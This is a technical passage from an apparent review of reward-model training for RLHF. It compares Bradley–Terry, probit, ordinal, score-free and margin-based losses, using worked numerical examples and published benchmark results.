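Bradley–Terry and probit can also learn different rewards from clean labels when judges are nearly unanimous. For a pair on which 99% of judges agree, the best-fitting reward gap is 4.60 under Bradley–Terry and 3.96 under probit at matched scale. With β at 1, the optimal policy after reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the better response by 99 under Bradley–Terry and by 52 under probit. The probit reward changes the policy less, though a policy that favours the better response 52 to 1 will seldom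 produce the other one.

The order of two responses can also change if no set of scores fits all the data. Suppose that judges prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 90% and B to C 99%, with 100 comparisons of each pair. Bradley–Terry then ranks responses by total wins, so A comes first with 145 wins to B's 144. The probit fit puts B first because it gives more weight to the difference between 90% and 99% than to the same number of points near 50%, while Bradley–Terry counts each point the same. But both models predict that judges would split within a point of 50–50 between A and B, so the reversal matters little.

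Sun and colleagues say people prefer the logistic curve because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient. They cite Arpad Elo and Mark Glickman, whose work is on rating players in games such as chess. A better fit to chess results is weak evidence about how labelers compare summaries, since a chess player's off day has no obvious counterpart in a labeler's reading of a text.

### What normal errors make easier

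The normal curve has one clear mathematical advantage, since sums and differences of normal variables stay normal. This helps when a reward model has to represent uncertainty in its scores.

Suppose that the developer's estimate of a reward gap has mean m and variance v. To predict a choice, she has to average the preference probability over every gap that might be the true one. With the probit curve the average has a short formula:

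P(A beats B) = Φ( m / √(1.702² + v) ).

If m is 2, the prediction falls from 88% when v is 0 to 78% when v is 4. With the logistic curve, the same average has no exact formula, so a program has to approximate it.

This explains much of the probit's appeal for Gaussian processes, the combination Chu and Ghahramani used. Under a Gaussian process, the scores of any set of items are jointly normal, with a larger variance for items unlike those in the data, so the formula gives cautious predictions for unfamiliar items. Such caution would help during reinforcement learning, but the advantage is limited because the distribution of the scores is no longer exactly normal under either curve once the developer has observed some choices, and practical methods usually approximate it.

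Normal errors also allow each response to have its own variance. If the errors for A and B have standard deviations s_A and s_B,

P(A beats B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ).

A joke that some judges love and others hate would have a large s_A. Thurstone considered five cases with different restrictions on the variances and correlations, and the usual probit model is the strictest.

Allowing error variances to differ between responses drops the assumption that only the difference in scores matters, and it has far larger effects than switching from a logistic to a normal curve. In one example, A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. If B has an error variance of 0.1 and the others 1, judges prefer A to B 83% of the time, B to C 83%, and A to C 92%. If B instead has a variance of 1 and the others 0.1, judges still prefer A to B and B to C 83% of the time, but they almost always prefer A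 to C. From the two 83% figures, an equal-variance probit would predict 97% for A over C, and Bradley–Terry would predict 96%.

Preference data provide little information about the variances. A gap of 1 with a total variance of 1 gives the same probability as a gap of 2 with a total variance of 4. When each response appears in only one comparison, a network can separate the gap from the variance only by finding features of the text that correlate with disagreement, and it needs enough similar pairs to learn them.

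### A distribution in place of a score

Several recent reward models return a distribution of scores for each response, as those of Siththaranjan and colleagues did. In 2024 Nicolai Dorka proposed one that uses quantile regression, which estimates chosen points of a distribution instead of its average. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) goes furthest from a fixed curve. Its ordinal probabilistic reward model (OPRM) treats the quality of a response as a whole number from 1 to 9 and learns a probability for each number.

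OPRM needs no added scoring layer. The language model reads the prompt and response in a template, and the developers take the probabilities it gives to the digits 1 to 9 as its next word, rescaled to add up to 1. The chance that the chosen response wins is the chance that its number is strictly higher than the rejected one's:

P = Σ_i p_chosen(i) × [p_rejected(1) + … + p_rejected(i − 1)],

and the loss is −log P. Suppose that the chosen response gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and that the rejected one gets a 6 or a 4 with equal probability. A 7 always wins and a 5 wins half the time, so P is 0.8. In use, the reward is the average number, here 6.2 against 5.0.

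The researchers started from a continuous version, which includes Bradley–Terry as the special case where every response has a Gumbel distribution of the same width. Computing that version generally requires random sampling, so they replaced it with nine numbers and an exact sum. The learned distributions can have several peaks, which the researchers present as a way to capture disagreement among judges.

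Besides dropping the logistic curve, OPRM can represent circular preferences in training, which is impossible with a single score per response. Suppose response A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. A beats B five times in nine, B beats C five times in nine, and C beats A five times in nine. All three average 5, so reinforcement learning receives the same reward for each.

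OPRM is a less natural model of judges than it first seems, for two reasons. First, its formula treats the two numbers as independent. If half the judges are generous and give A an 8 and B a 7, and the other half are strict and give A a 3 and B a 2, every judge prefers A, but independent draws put A ahead only 75% of the time. Second, the formula counts equal numbers as a loss for both sides. If the network gives both responses a 5 with certainty, the probability of either label is zero and the loss is infinite. For a pair on which judges split evenly, the loss is lower when the network gives one response an equal chance of a 1 or a 9 and the other a certain 5 than when it gives both the same distribution.

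A second training method, region flooding tuning, adds an absolute standard to address the missing zero point of ordinary reward models. Its data also label responses as good, normal or bad, and training shifts the probabilities of their scores towards 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. On 100 good and 100 bad responses picked by experts, plain OPRM generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below, and the tuned version pushed the scores towards the two ends of the scale. That improvement comes from the extra labels, which a Bradley–Terry model could also use.

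The researchers trained versions of the Qwen2.5 language model with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 examples, then tested them on four benchmarks of responses whose relative quality is known. The 32-billion version averaged 74.2%, against 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best earlier model tested. The abstract reports gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over previous reward models, but those models also differ in size and training data.

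In the fairest comparison, replacing the OPRM loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model made results 1.1% to 2.1% worse across the benchmarks. On role-playing responses, 7-billion-parameter models trained on 31,000 examples picked the better of two responses 70.4% of the time with Bradley–Terry, 71.0% with Bradley–Terry plus a margin, and 71.3% with OPRM. When the researchers added the same amount of general data, the margin version did best, at 75.3%, compared with 74.4% for OPRM and 73.8% for plain Bradley–Terry.

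OPRM's advantage over the standard loss is therefore about one or two points, and a simple margin recovers some or all of it on the role-playing task. Its calibration tests compare OPRM with the untrained language model and measure whether responses land in the right quality group, so they don't show whether OPRM predicts how judges split more accurately than Bradley–Terry does. The swap also doesn't show how a probit would perform, because OPRM replaces one number with nine probabilities and limits the scores to a fixed range, while a probit reward model would change only the curve. The arithmetic suggests that a probit's effect on accuracy would be smaller still.

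## Can a reward be learned without assuming the curve, or even a score?

Developers can learn which responses people prefer without assuming the logistic curve, and some methods don't give responses scores at all. But without a known curve, it takes more data to learn how much better one response is than another, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the size of that difference. Without scores, a developer can judge a response only by comparing it with another.

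### Scores with an unknown curve

Suppose each response has one score, and the probability that judges prefer one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The link function, which turns that gap into a probability, could be any curve that rises with the gap. If judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, they should prefer A to C at least 75% of the time. The exact figure depends on the curve, and under Bradley–Terry it is 90%.

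If A is chosen over B as often as B is chosen over C, the two gaps in score are equal, whatever the curve is. The scores of A, B and C could then be 2, 1 and 0 or 20, 10 and 0, but not 4, 1 and 0. With many closely spaced responses, such comparisons would fix the relative size of every gap, and the developer could allow for the unknown scale of the scores when choosing β.

The curve matters more when there are few responses. If judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, then without knowing the curve we can tell only that the reward gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C. Under the logistic curve, it is 2.7 times as large. Assuming a curve provides information that the developer would otherwise need more comparisons to get.

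Some preferences don't fit any curve. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes a buyer choosing between four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Car 1 is the most comfortable and car 4 the least. If one car is more efficient by at least 10 kilometres per litre, the buyer always picks it. Otherwise she usually picks the more comfortable car.

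| Comparison | Deciding factor | Chance of picking the first car |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 or car 2 | Comfort | 6 in 8 |
| Car 3 or car 4 | Comfort | 5 in 8 |
| Car 1 or car 3 | Comfort | 7 in 8 |
| Car 2 or car 4 | Fuel | 8 in 8 |

The first two rows imply that car 1 leads car 2 by more than car 3 leads car 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both sides shows that car 1 leads car 3 by more than car 2 leads car 4. The last two rows imply the opposite, so no scores fit these choices under any increasing curve. The buyer's rule resembles the instructions for judging Hopper clips.

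### An order without scores

The buyer's choices do satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means the items can be ranked so that each one is at least as likely to beat any rival as the items below it are. Every model with scores and an increasing curve meets this condition, but so do many models without scores.

Strong stochastic transitivity allows some effects of similarity that no link function can represent. Suppose A+ is response A with one factual error corrected, and B is a quite different response that judges like as much as A. Judges prefer A+ to A 95% of the time but prefer A+ to B only 52% of the time. If A and B had equal scores, judges would have to prefer A+ to each of them at the same rate. The order A+, B, A still satisfies strong stochastic transitivity.

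Adding one more response breaks the condition. Let B+ be a corrected version of B that beats B 95% of the time and A 52% of the time. A does worse than B against A+ but better than B against B+, so the condition lets neither rank above the other. A weaker condition, which requires only that a higher-ranked response win at least half of its comparisons with a lower-ranked one, would allow these win rates. But Shah and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the estimation error under this weaker condition is almost as large as with no assumption.

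They also cite experiments from 1959 to 1997 in which models with a fixed curve fitted people's choices poorly. The latest experiment rejected every curve it tested, while strong stochastic transitivity usually held. Bradley's model had usually fitted his food data well, so whether a fixed curve fits may depend on what people are comparing.

In theory, dropping the scores reduces accuracy only a little. If we compare each pair of n items once, the average squared error of the estimated preference probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/n under Bradley–Terry or probit. Under strong stochastic transitivity, which doesn't assume scores, the best method achieves the same rate to within a factor of log² n.

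The method that Shah and colleagues prove to be this accurate is slow because it searches through every possible order of the items, and they suspect that no fast algorithm can replace the search. A fast alternative, which simplifies the table of results by discarding its weaker patterns, has an error proportional to 1/√n for n items. With 10,000 items, that is 1/100 instead of 1/10,000, ignoring constant factors.

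In their simulations, a probit model fitted data from Bradley–Terry judges well, as expected from how close the two curves are. It fitted badly when the simulated judges picked the better item 90% of the time, regardless of how far apart the two items were. In that case, adding more items didn't reduce the probit model's error, but the fast alternative kept improving.

These results are hard to apply to reward models because the error depends on the number of comparisons per item. When each response appears in only one comparison, the theory gives no guarantee. Reward models avoid this problem by computing scores from the text, but an order over a fixed list of items can't be used to rank a response that no judge has seen.

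The simplest method is to rank items by the number of comparisons they win, as Shah and Wainwright (2015) do in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*. They prove, without assuming anything about the preference probabilities, that no method can find the top items with fewer comparisons, up to a constant factor. This is a ranking by Borda count, so it still depends on which other items are in the data.

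Win counting also needs many comparisons per item. Suppose one response beats 60% of its rivals and another beats 50%. After one comparison each, the better response has more wins 30% of the time and fewer wins 20% of the time, and the two tie half the time. Putting them in the right order 95% of the time takes about 130 comparisons each.

### Improving a policy by majority vote

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, train a policy under an unknown curve without estimating any rewards. Each round of their method has three steps:

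1. Make a copy of the policy and change all its weights slightly in a random direction.
2. Let both policies act, and ask a judge to compare their results in N pairs.
3. If the changed policy wins the majority, move the original's weights in that direction. Otherwise, move them the opposite way.

The method uses only the sign of the difference between the two policies. It assumes that the curve is smooth and symmetric, gives 50% at a gap of 0, and rises everywhere. Under any such curve, judges are more likely to prefer the result with the higher reward.

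But comparing policies is harder than comparing results. Suppose one policy always earns 3, while another earns 10 in 40% of its runs and 0 in the rest, for an average of 4. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry curve and see one run of each, they prefer the second policy's run only 43% of the time. If they could compare the averages of 100 runs, they would prefer the second policy about 72% of the time. Zhang and Ying's theory therefore lets the judge compare batches of runs, though they doubt that people can average large batches accurately.

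They prove that the policy approaches a point where no small change to its weights would improve the average reward, though a different policy might still do better. One part of their error bound falls with the fourth root of N, the number of comparisons per round, so halving that part takes 16 times as many comparisons. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of weights, which is about 84,000 for a language model with 7 billion weights, so the proof offers little reassurance at that scale.

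The experiments used small networks to control two simulated robots. The simulated judge followed either the logistic curve or a straight line, and compared one run of each policy per round. The table shows the average reward of the final policies.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judge | HalfCheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, linear judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
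| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG, an earlier method by the same researchers, works similarly but uses the logistic curve to estimate the size of the reward difference as well as its sign. It did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when the judge was logistic. When the judge was linear, ZPG's reward fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, compared with 3% and 2% for Sign-SZPO. Zhang and Ying explain that ZPG still moved in the right direction but took steps of the wrong size, so a lower learning rate would reduce the damage.

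The poor results for reward models had little to do with the curve, since they were almost as bad when the assumed curve was right. Christiano and colleagues had trained similar robots successfully with reward models, so the low scores may be due to a setup with only one comparison between updates.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry network can converge on the true preference probabilities, but they also argue that reward models don't need to be so precise. A developer uses a reward model to find good responses, and any increasing transformation of the true reward ranks the same response highest. They therefore propose a simpler goal, order consistency, which is how often the model's ordering of two responses matches the judge's label. They assume that judges label a pair correctly more often as the gap between the true rewards widens, but they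 don't assume a particular curve.

One theorem guarantees that a model that agrees with the labels often enough also agrees with the true order, but its conditions are demanding. For example, it guarantees the right order on about 91% of pairs if the model agrees with 99.95% of the labels and judges are at least 99.5% accurate on nearly every pair. It doesn't apply unless the model agrees with more than 85% of the labels. InstructGPT's reward model agreed with 72.4% of the labels from the labelers it had trained on.

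The goal suggests another way to train. Instead of comparing two scores, a classifier reads one response at a time and predicts whether the judge chose or rejected it. If s is the classifier's output, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(s_chosen) − log σ(−s_rejected).

The output s estimates the log odds that a response wins its comparison, without taking the rival into account, and the developer uses s as the reward. Like win counting, this measures a response's average chance of winning. The labels don't need to come in pairs, and the developer can use any standard classifier, including methods based on decision trees.

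Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs. They used three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without extra fine-tuning, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Published reward models labelled the training data, with random errors that followed the logistic curve and affected between 5% and 38% of labels. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the published model that had labelled its training data scored that response.

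The classifiers generally did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its results worsened faster as errors increased. On the project's website, Sun, Shen and Ton say more cautiously that the classifiers performed comparably in most experiments.

The simulated judges followed the logistic curve exactly, so this result isn't evidence against the curve. The result suggests that fitting the correct model isn't always the best way to learn an order from noisy labels.

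Sun and colleagues also tested their proposal to compare responses to different prompts. It gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality. When their quality differed widely, the benefit shrank, but the method did no clear harm. But the simulated judge scored responses to every prompt on one scale, which made these comparisons easier for it than they might be for people.

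### When the size of the gap matters

Picking the best of 500 responses depends only on their order, so it couldn't reveal errors in the size of the gaps between their scores. Sun and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because it would have meant fine-tuning a language model in each of 12,000 runs. They argue, soundly, that order is enough for methods that sample responses and pick one, and for some simple decision problems.

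In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and the penalty's coefficient β is 1. If their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the best policy produces them with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 4, the order is the same but the probabilities are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94.

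The classifier itself distorts gaps in this way. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and judges follow Bradley–Terry and compare every pair equally often. The best response wins 81% of its comparisons, the middle one 50% and the worst 19%, so with unlimited data the classifier's scores are 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The best policy for these scores writes the best response 77% of the time, instead of 67% under the true rewards. A larger β could correct this example, but if the true rewards were 0, 1 and 4, the classifier would turn gaps of 1 and 3 into 1.34 and 3.84, and no single β corrects both gaps.

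The gaps between rewards can matter even without a penalty. Suppose one policy always writes the middle of three responses, and another writes the best and the worst equally often. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, both average 1. If the best response's reward is 4 instead, the second policy averages 2. An unrestricted policy would write the best response every time, but training changes a language model gradually and through shared weights, so it often has to trade better answers to some prompts for worse answers to others.

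Bradley–Terry's gaps between scores may not be right either, since they reflect only how reliably judges agree. But a developer who learns only an order still has to choose gaps before starting reinforcement learning, and the order gives her no basis for choosing them.

### Preferences that no scores can fit

If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, knowing the right curve doesn't help. Bradley–Terry gives the three responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, for an average loss of 0.693. A model that predicted the 70% preferences would have a loss of 0.611. These preferences also violate strong stochastic transitivity, because they don't put the responses in any order.

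A general preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that judges prefer the first, without giving each response its own score. The only requirement is that the probabilities for the two orders of the responses add up to 1. The model can represent any pattern of choices between pairs, including the cycle, the car buyer's rule and the effects of similarity.

This freedom makes a general model harder to learn. For 100 responses, Bradley–Terry has 99 free parameters, while a general model has 4,950, one for each pair. A neural network makes learning easier by sharing weights between similar pairs, but without Bradley–Terry's assumptions, two comparisons don't imply how a third should turn out.

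Other models lie between these extremes. In the blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims published in 2016, each item has an attacking value a and a defending value b, or several of each. The probability that i beats j is

σ(a_i b_j − a_j b_i).

If every b is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The (a, b) values (0.99, 0) for A, (−0.49, 0.86) for B and (−0.49, −0.86) for C reproduce the 70% cycle. The model still uses the logistic curve, but its input is no longer the difference between two scores.

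Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, generalize this approach. They keep the logistic curve and assume that a few patterns explain most of the table of log odds, without fixing the number of patterns. Fitting their model is a convex problem, so it avoids the search through orders. They also prove that no method can improve on its rate of error in general.

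That rate is slower than Bradley–Terry's. The error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons per item, so with 100 comparisons per item the bound is proportional to 1/10, instead of 1/100 for Bradley–Terry. The theory also requires comparisons per item to grow at least as fast as log n, whereas reward-modelling data typically have only one per item.

Lee and Chen tested their model on professional matches in tennis and the strategy game StarCraft II. It predicted StarCraft results better than Bradley–Terry, and it remained competitive when the data mostly followed a single ranking. In the best StarCraft model, more than 70% of groups of three players violated stochastic transitivity. If the players' chances against one another were independent random numbers, 75% would violate it, so a single ranking seems to explain little of the estimated pattern.

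StarCraft players choose between strategies that counter one another, but it isn't clear that responses to a prompt are related in this way. There is still little evidence that people's preferences between texts are circular, so these models could help much less in reward modelling than in StarCraft.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Without scores, developers need another definition of the best policy. In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed using the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that judges prefer its response. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can raise its payoff by changing its policy alone. This game has an equilibrium in which both sides use the same policy, and judges prefer no other policy to it more than half the time.

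Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study this game with a KL penalty on each side. The equilibrium is unique, and its policy π* satisfies

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y beats π*) / β) / Z,

where P(y beats π*) is the average chance that judges prefer y to a response from π*. This is the formula for the best policy under a reward model, except that the reward now depends on the policy itself. IPO also rewards a response for its chance of winning, but against rivals from a fixed source.

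The change of rivals matters in the earlier example, where 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and Bradley–Terry puts B first. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy always writes A, because 60% of judges prefer it to each of the other two responses.

With a penalty, the result depends on β. If the reference policy produces the three equally often and β is 0.1, the equilibrium policy produces A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%. If β is 1, it produces A 36% of the time, B 37% and C 27%. The stronger penalty keeps C common enough that B's wins against it put B narrowly ahead.

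In the 70% cycle, Bradley–Terry gives all three responses equal scores, so reinforcement learning would not change a reference policy that writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, although a policy that always wrote C would beat it 64% of the time. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy writes each response a third of the time, and no other policy beats it. But if the cycle comes from three groups of users with different tastes, this policy gives each user a random response, when it might be better to find out which group the user belongs to.

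One way to look for the equilibrium is self-play, which Gokul Swamy and colleagues developed for preference learning in 2024. A single policy writes both responses, and training makes the preferred one more likely. Always switching to whatever beats the current policy would go around the cycle forever, with C replacing A, B replacing C, and A replacing B. Averaging the policies over time, or limiting how far each update can move the policy, prevents this.

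Training also takes more computation. To estimate how often each of 64 responses beats the current policy, a general preference model might compare each response with 8 rivals sampled from that policy. This takes 512 forward passes, compared with 64 for a reward model. The rivals also need replacing as the policy changes.

Wu and colleagues find that learning the equilibrium can take less data than earlier theory suggested. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, obtains a preference between them, refits the model, and updates the policy to the model's equilibrium. The total shortfall from the best policy grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas the previous guarantee grew with the square root. With a fixed dataset, halving the error takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times.

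The algorithm uses its current estimates directly, without the pessimism that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao needed. This works because the KL penalty prevents the equilibrium policy from making any response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference policy, so samples from the reference policy cover the responses the equilibrium policy is likely to give. But the guarantee also contains this factor, which is 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so the bound is weak when the penalty is small.

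In simulations, this simple approach performed about as well as more complicated ones. The theory assumes that the true preference model is among the candidates and that the algorithm can compute the equilibrium exactly in each round. A language model can write too many responses for an exact calculation, so developers have to approximate the equilibrium by sampling.

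## Have other training targets beaten it in direct comparisons?

A few training targets have beaten the Bradley–Terry loss, mostly by a point or two, in tests that used the same data and starting language model. They used more information than which of two responses the judge chose, usually how strongly the judge preferred it. The plain Bradley–Terry loss was still the usual way to train a reward model in 2026, although developers now get some of their rewards from programs that check answers.

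### Ratings and choices on the same responses

A reward model can learn from ratings by regression, predicting the number a judge gave and minimizing the squared error. To compare this fairly with the Bradley–Terry loss, researchers need ratings and choices for the same responses. Turning ratings into choices loses information, because two responses that both scored 3 give no choice.

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, then marked one response as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three closest answers. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training.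 The filtering made the labels more reliable, but it also removed much of the disagreement that a link function is meant to describe.

The preference labels and helpfulness ratings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

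Every model started from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Besides regression, the researchers tried three losses on the choices, with m equal to 1, 2 or 3 for a slight, ordinary or strong preference:

- plain Bradley–Terry: −log σ(Δ)
- margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- scaled: −m log σ(Δ)

The margin and scaled losses use the same information in different ways. Suppose 60 judges slightly prefer A to B, and 40 judges think B is much better. The plain loss ignores strength, so the best-fitting gap is log(60/40), or 0.41 in A's favour. The scaled loss counts each strong vote three times, which gives B 120 votes to A's 60 and a best-fitting gap of −0.69. The margin loss gives 0.40, almost the same as the plain loss. A margin increases the size of each label's gradient, but never above 1, whereas scaling triples the gradient of a strong vote. The scaled loss can therefore reflect a minority's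 strong objections, provided that "much better" means the same to different people.

The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. The overall score is the average accuracy over four categories.

| Training target | Trained from the language model | Trained further from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | n/a |
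| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4% | n/a |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Chance shifts scores on a test of this size by about half a point, so regression and the scaled loss tied, and the scaled loss probably beat the plain one. The ranking also depends on how the categories are averaged. Plain Bradley–Terry had the highest score of the five on reasoning, at 97.9%, but did worse than the scaled loss on safety and on the harder chat questions. Böhm and colleagues found in 2019 that training on pairs worked better than training with squared error, but here neither had a clear advantage once the data recorded how strong each preference was.

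Training the regression model further with the scaled loss gave the best result in the table. The researchers then moved the weights further in the direction they had shifted during this second stage and reached 94.1%, the highest score among more than 140 models on the RewardBench leaderboard as of 1 October 2024. The combined model learned from both sets of labels, so the gain may come from the extra information rather than from mixing two losses.

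*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why Bradley–Terry training and regression on ratings might help each other. If regression brings each score to within 0.1 of its true value, the gap between two scores is wrong by at most 0.2. The Bradley–Terry loss never changes by more than the gap does, so it is also off by at most 0.2. In practice, this helps only to the extent that the ratings reflect the qualities that decide people's choices.

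Regression also gives the scores a fixed zero. Its outputs mostly stay between 0 and 4, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The rewards from NVIDIA's best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark, and a single reward meant little without the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

The training data and the reinforcement learning algorithm mattered more than the loss. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results in which 70-billion-parameter models trained on Anthropic's public data scored below 60% on the harder chat questions, while a model trained on HelpSteer2 ratings scored above 80%. Changing the loss on the new data moved that score by 7 points at most. They also trained language models with DPO, using the plain, margin and scaled losses. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, these scored 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%, each with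 a standard error of about 1.7 points. With the best reward model, replacing PPO with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the score on another AI-judged test from 58.6 to 85.0.

### Margins that depend on the strength of a preference

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) had used a margin two years earlier. It set m to 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 according to how much better the annotator thought the chosen response was, and also tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The margin helped the reward model on pairs with a clear winner, and the larger margins helped more.

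With a margin in the loss, the gap between two scores is no longer the log odds of a choice. If judges split 73 to 27 over a pair, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 0.99, which is the log odds. With a margin of 1 on every label, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.64, and with a margin of 3, at 3.5.

The margin loss corresponds to an incomplete model of a judge. Suppose a judge perceives the gap Δ with logistic noise, and calls a response slightly better if the perceived gap exceeds 1, better if it exceeds 2, and much better if it exceeds 3. Then σ(Δ − m), where m is the threshold for the recorded label, is the probability of a preference at least as strong as the one recorded. If every threshold is the same, this is the Rao–Kupper model of ties. But the margin loss leaves out the upper limit that a label implies. A judge who marked "slightly better" perceived a gap of no more than 2, yet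 the loss keeps falling as Δ grows on that pair.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2's margin loss to train UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, for *UltraFeedback*. Its new training data came from GPT-4, which scored four responses to each prompt for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. UltraRM agreed with human choices 71.0% of the time on average over four datasets, compared with 60.1% for the best open rival tested on all four. That rival had a smaller base model and different training data, so the lead doesn't show that the margin helped. In a more controlled comparison of labels, the researchers replaced the average of the four scores with one overall score from GPT-4, and accuracy fell to 69.9%.

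*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that a margin alone brought only minor gains on strongly preferred pairs, because the differences within those pairs were already large, but that adding margins to all the data helped. Meta's developers dropped the margin for Llama 3, and Lambert writes that they saw diminishing improvements from it after scaling up. NVIDIA's results fit that decision, since the margin loss did no better than the plain one when training started from the language model.

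One possible reason for these mixed results is that people use rating scales inconsistently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, replace the scale with another comparison. A judge sees two pairs in which the better response is already known, and says which preference is stronger. The gap on the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

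loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak).

If both gaps are currently 1, the loss is 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training widens the gap on the stronger pair. Training treats Δ_weak as a constant, because otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The researchers also limit Δ_weak to a fixed range, since the margins could otherwise grow until training became unstable. The two pairs can come from different prompts because each gap is calculated within its own prompt. With enough such judgements, a developer could in principle learn the relative size of the gaps without assuming a link function, though this method still uses the logistic curve.

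They applied the idea to DPO with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the UltraFeedback data, and averaged the results over six runs. In the main experiments, they judged the strength of preferences by the differences between GPT-4 scores. One version paired preferences at random. The other, called iterative, compared every preference with two weaker ones, so that slight preferences appeared as often as strong ones.

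| Version of DPO | Accuracy on held-out pairs | RewardBench | Wins against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2% | 75.5% | n/a |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| Margin from GPT-4's scores | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Scaled | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |

The random version beat plain DPO on RewardBench by more than 3 points, which clearly favours a training target that includes strength. The last column is less reliable because UltraRM judged those contests. It was trained on UltraFeedback with a margin loss, so it could favour models trained in a similar way, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of the prompts they both judged. On AlpacaEval the random version scored 14.2% and plain DPO 11.7%, with an uncertainty of about one point on each.

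The iterative version ordered held-out pairs far more accurately than the others, but the random version wrote better responses. Chittepu and colleagues think that the iterative version fitted noisy, slight preferences at the expense of strong ones. Higher accuracy on held-out pairs therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy.

In a smaller test with 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1-mini judged directly which preferences were stronger. The random version again won most often against plain DPO, but all five methods scored within a point of one another on RewardBench.

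### Labels on single responses

In some tasks, each response can be labelled without comparing it to another. For example, a program can mark an answer to a maths problem as correct or incorrect. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from such labels. After every token (a word or part of a word), the model predicts whether the response will end in a correct answer. The loss at each token is binary cross-entropy, as in Bradley–Terry training, but it uses the probability of a correct answer instead of the probability of a preference. Process reward models are similar but learn from a label on each reasoning step.

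This approach can use data that pairwise training would discard. If a language model answers a problem correctly 90% of the time, only 18% of random pairs of its answers contain one right and one wrong answer. The other 82% give no preference, though every answer in them has a correctness label.

Single labels, however, mix the quality of a response with the difficulty of its prompt. Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right on easy problems and 10% right on hard ones. A network that recognises hard problems but can't tell right answers from wrong ones can cut its average loss from 0.69 to 0.33 by predicting 0.9 for easy problems and 0.1 for hard ones. It would still be useless for choosing between answers to the same problem. In the Bradley–Terry loss, anything that depends only on the prompt cancels, so the network can't lower its loss this way.

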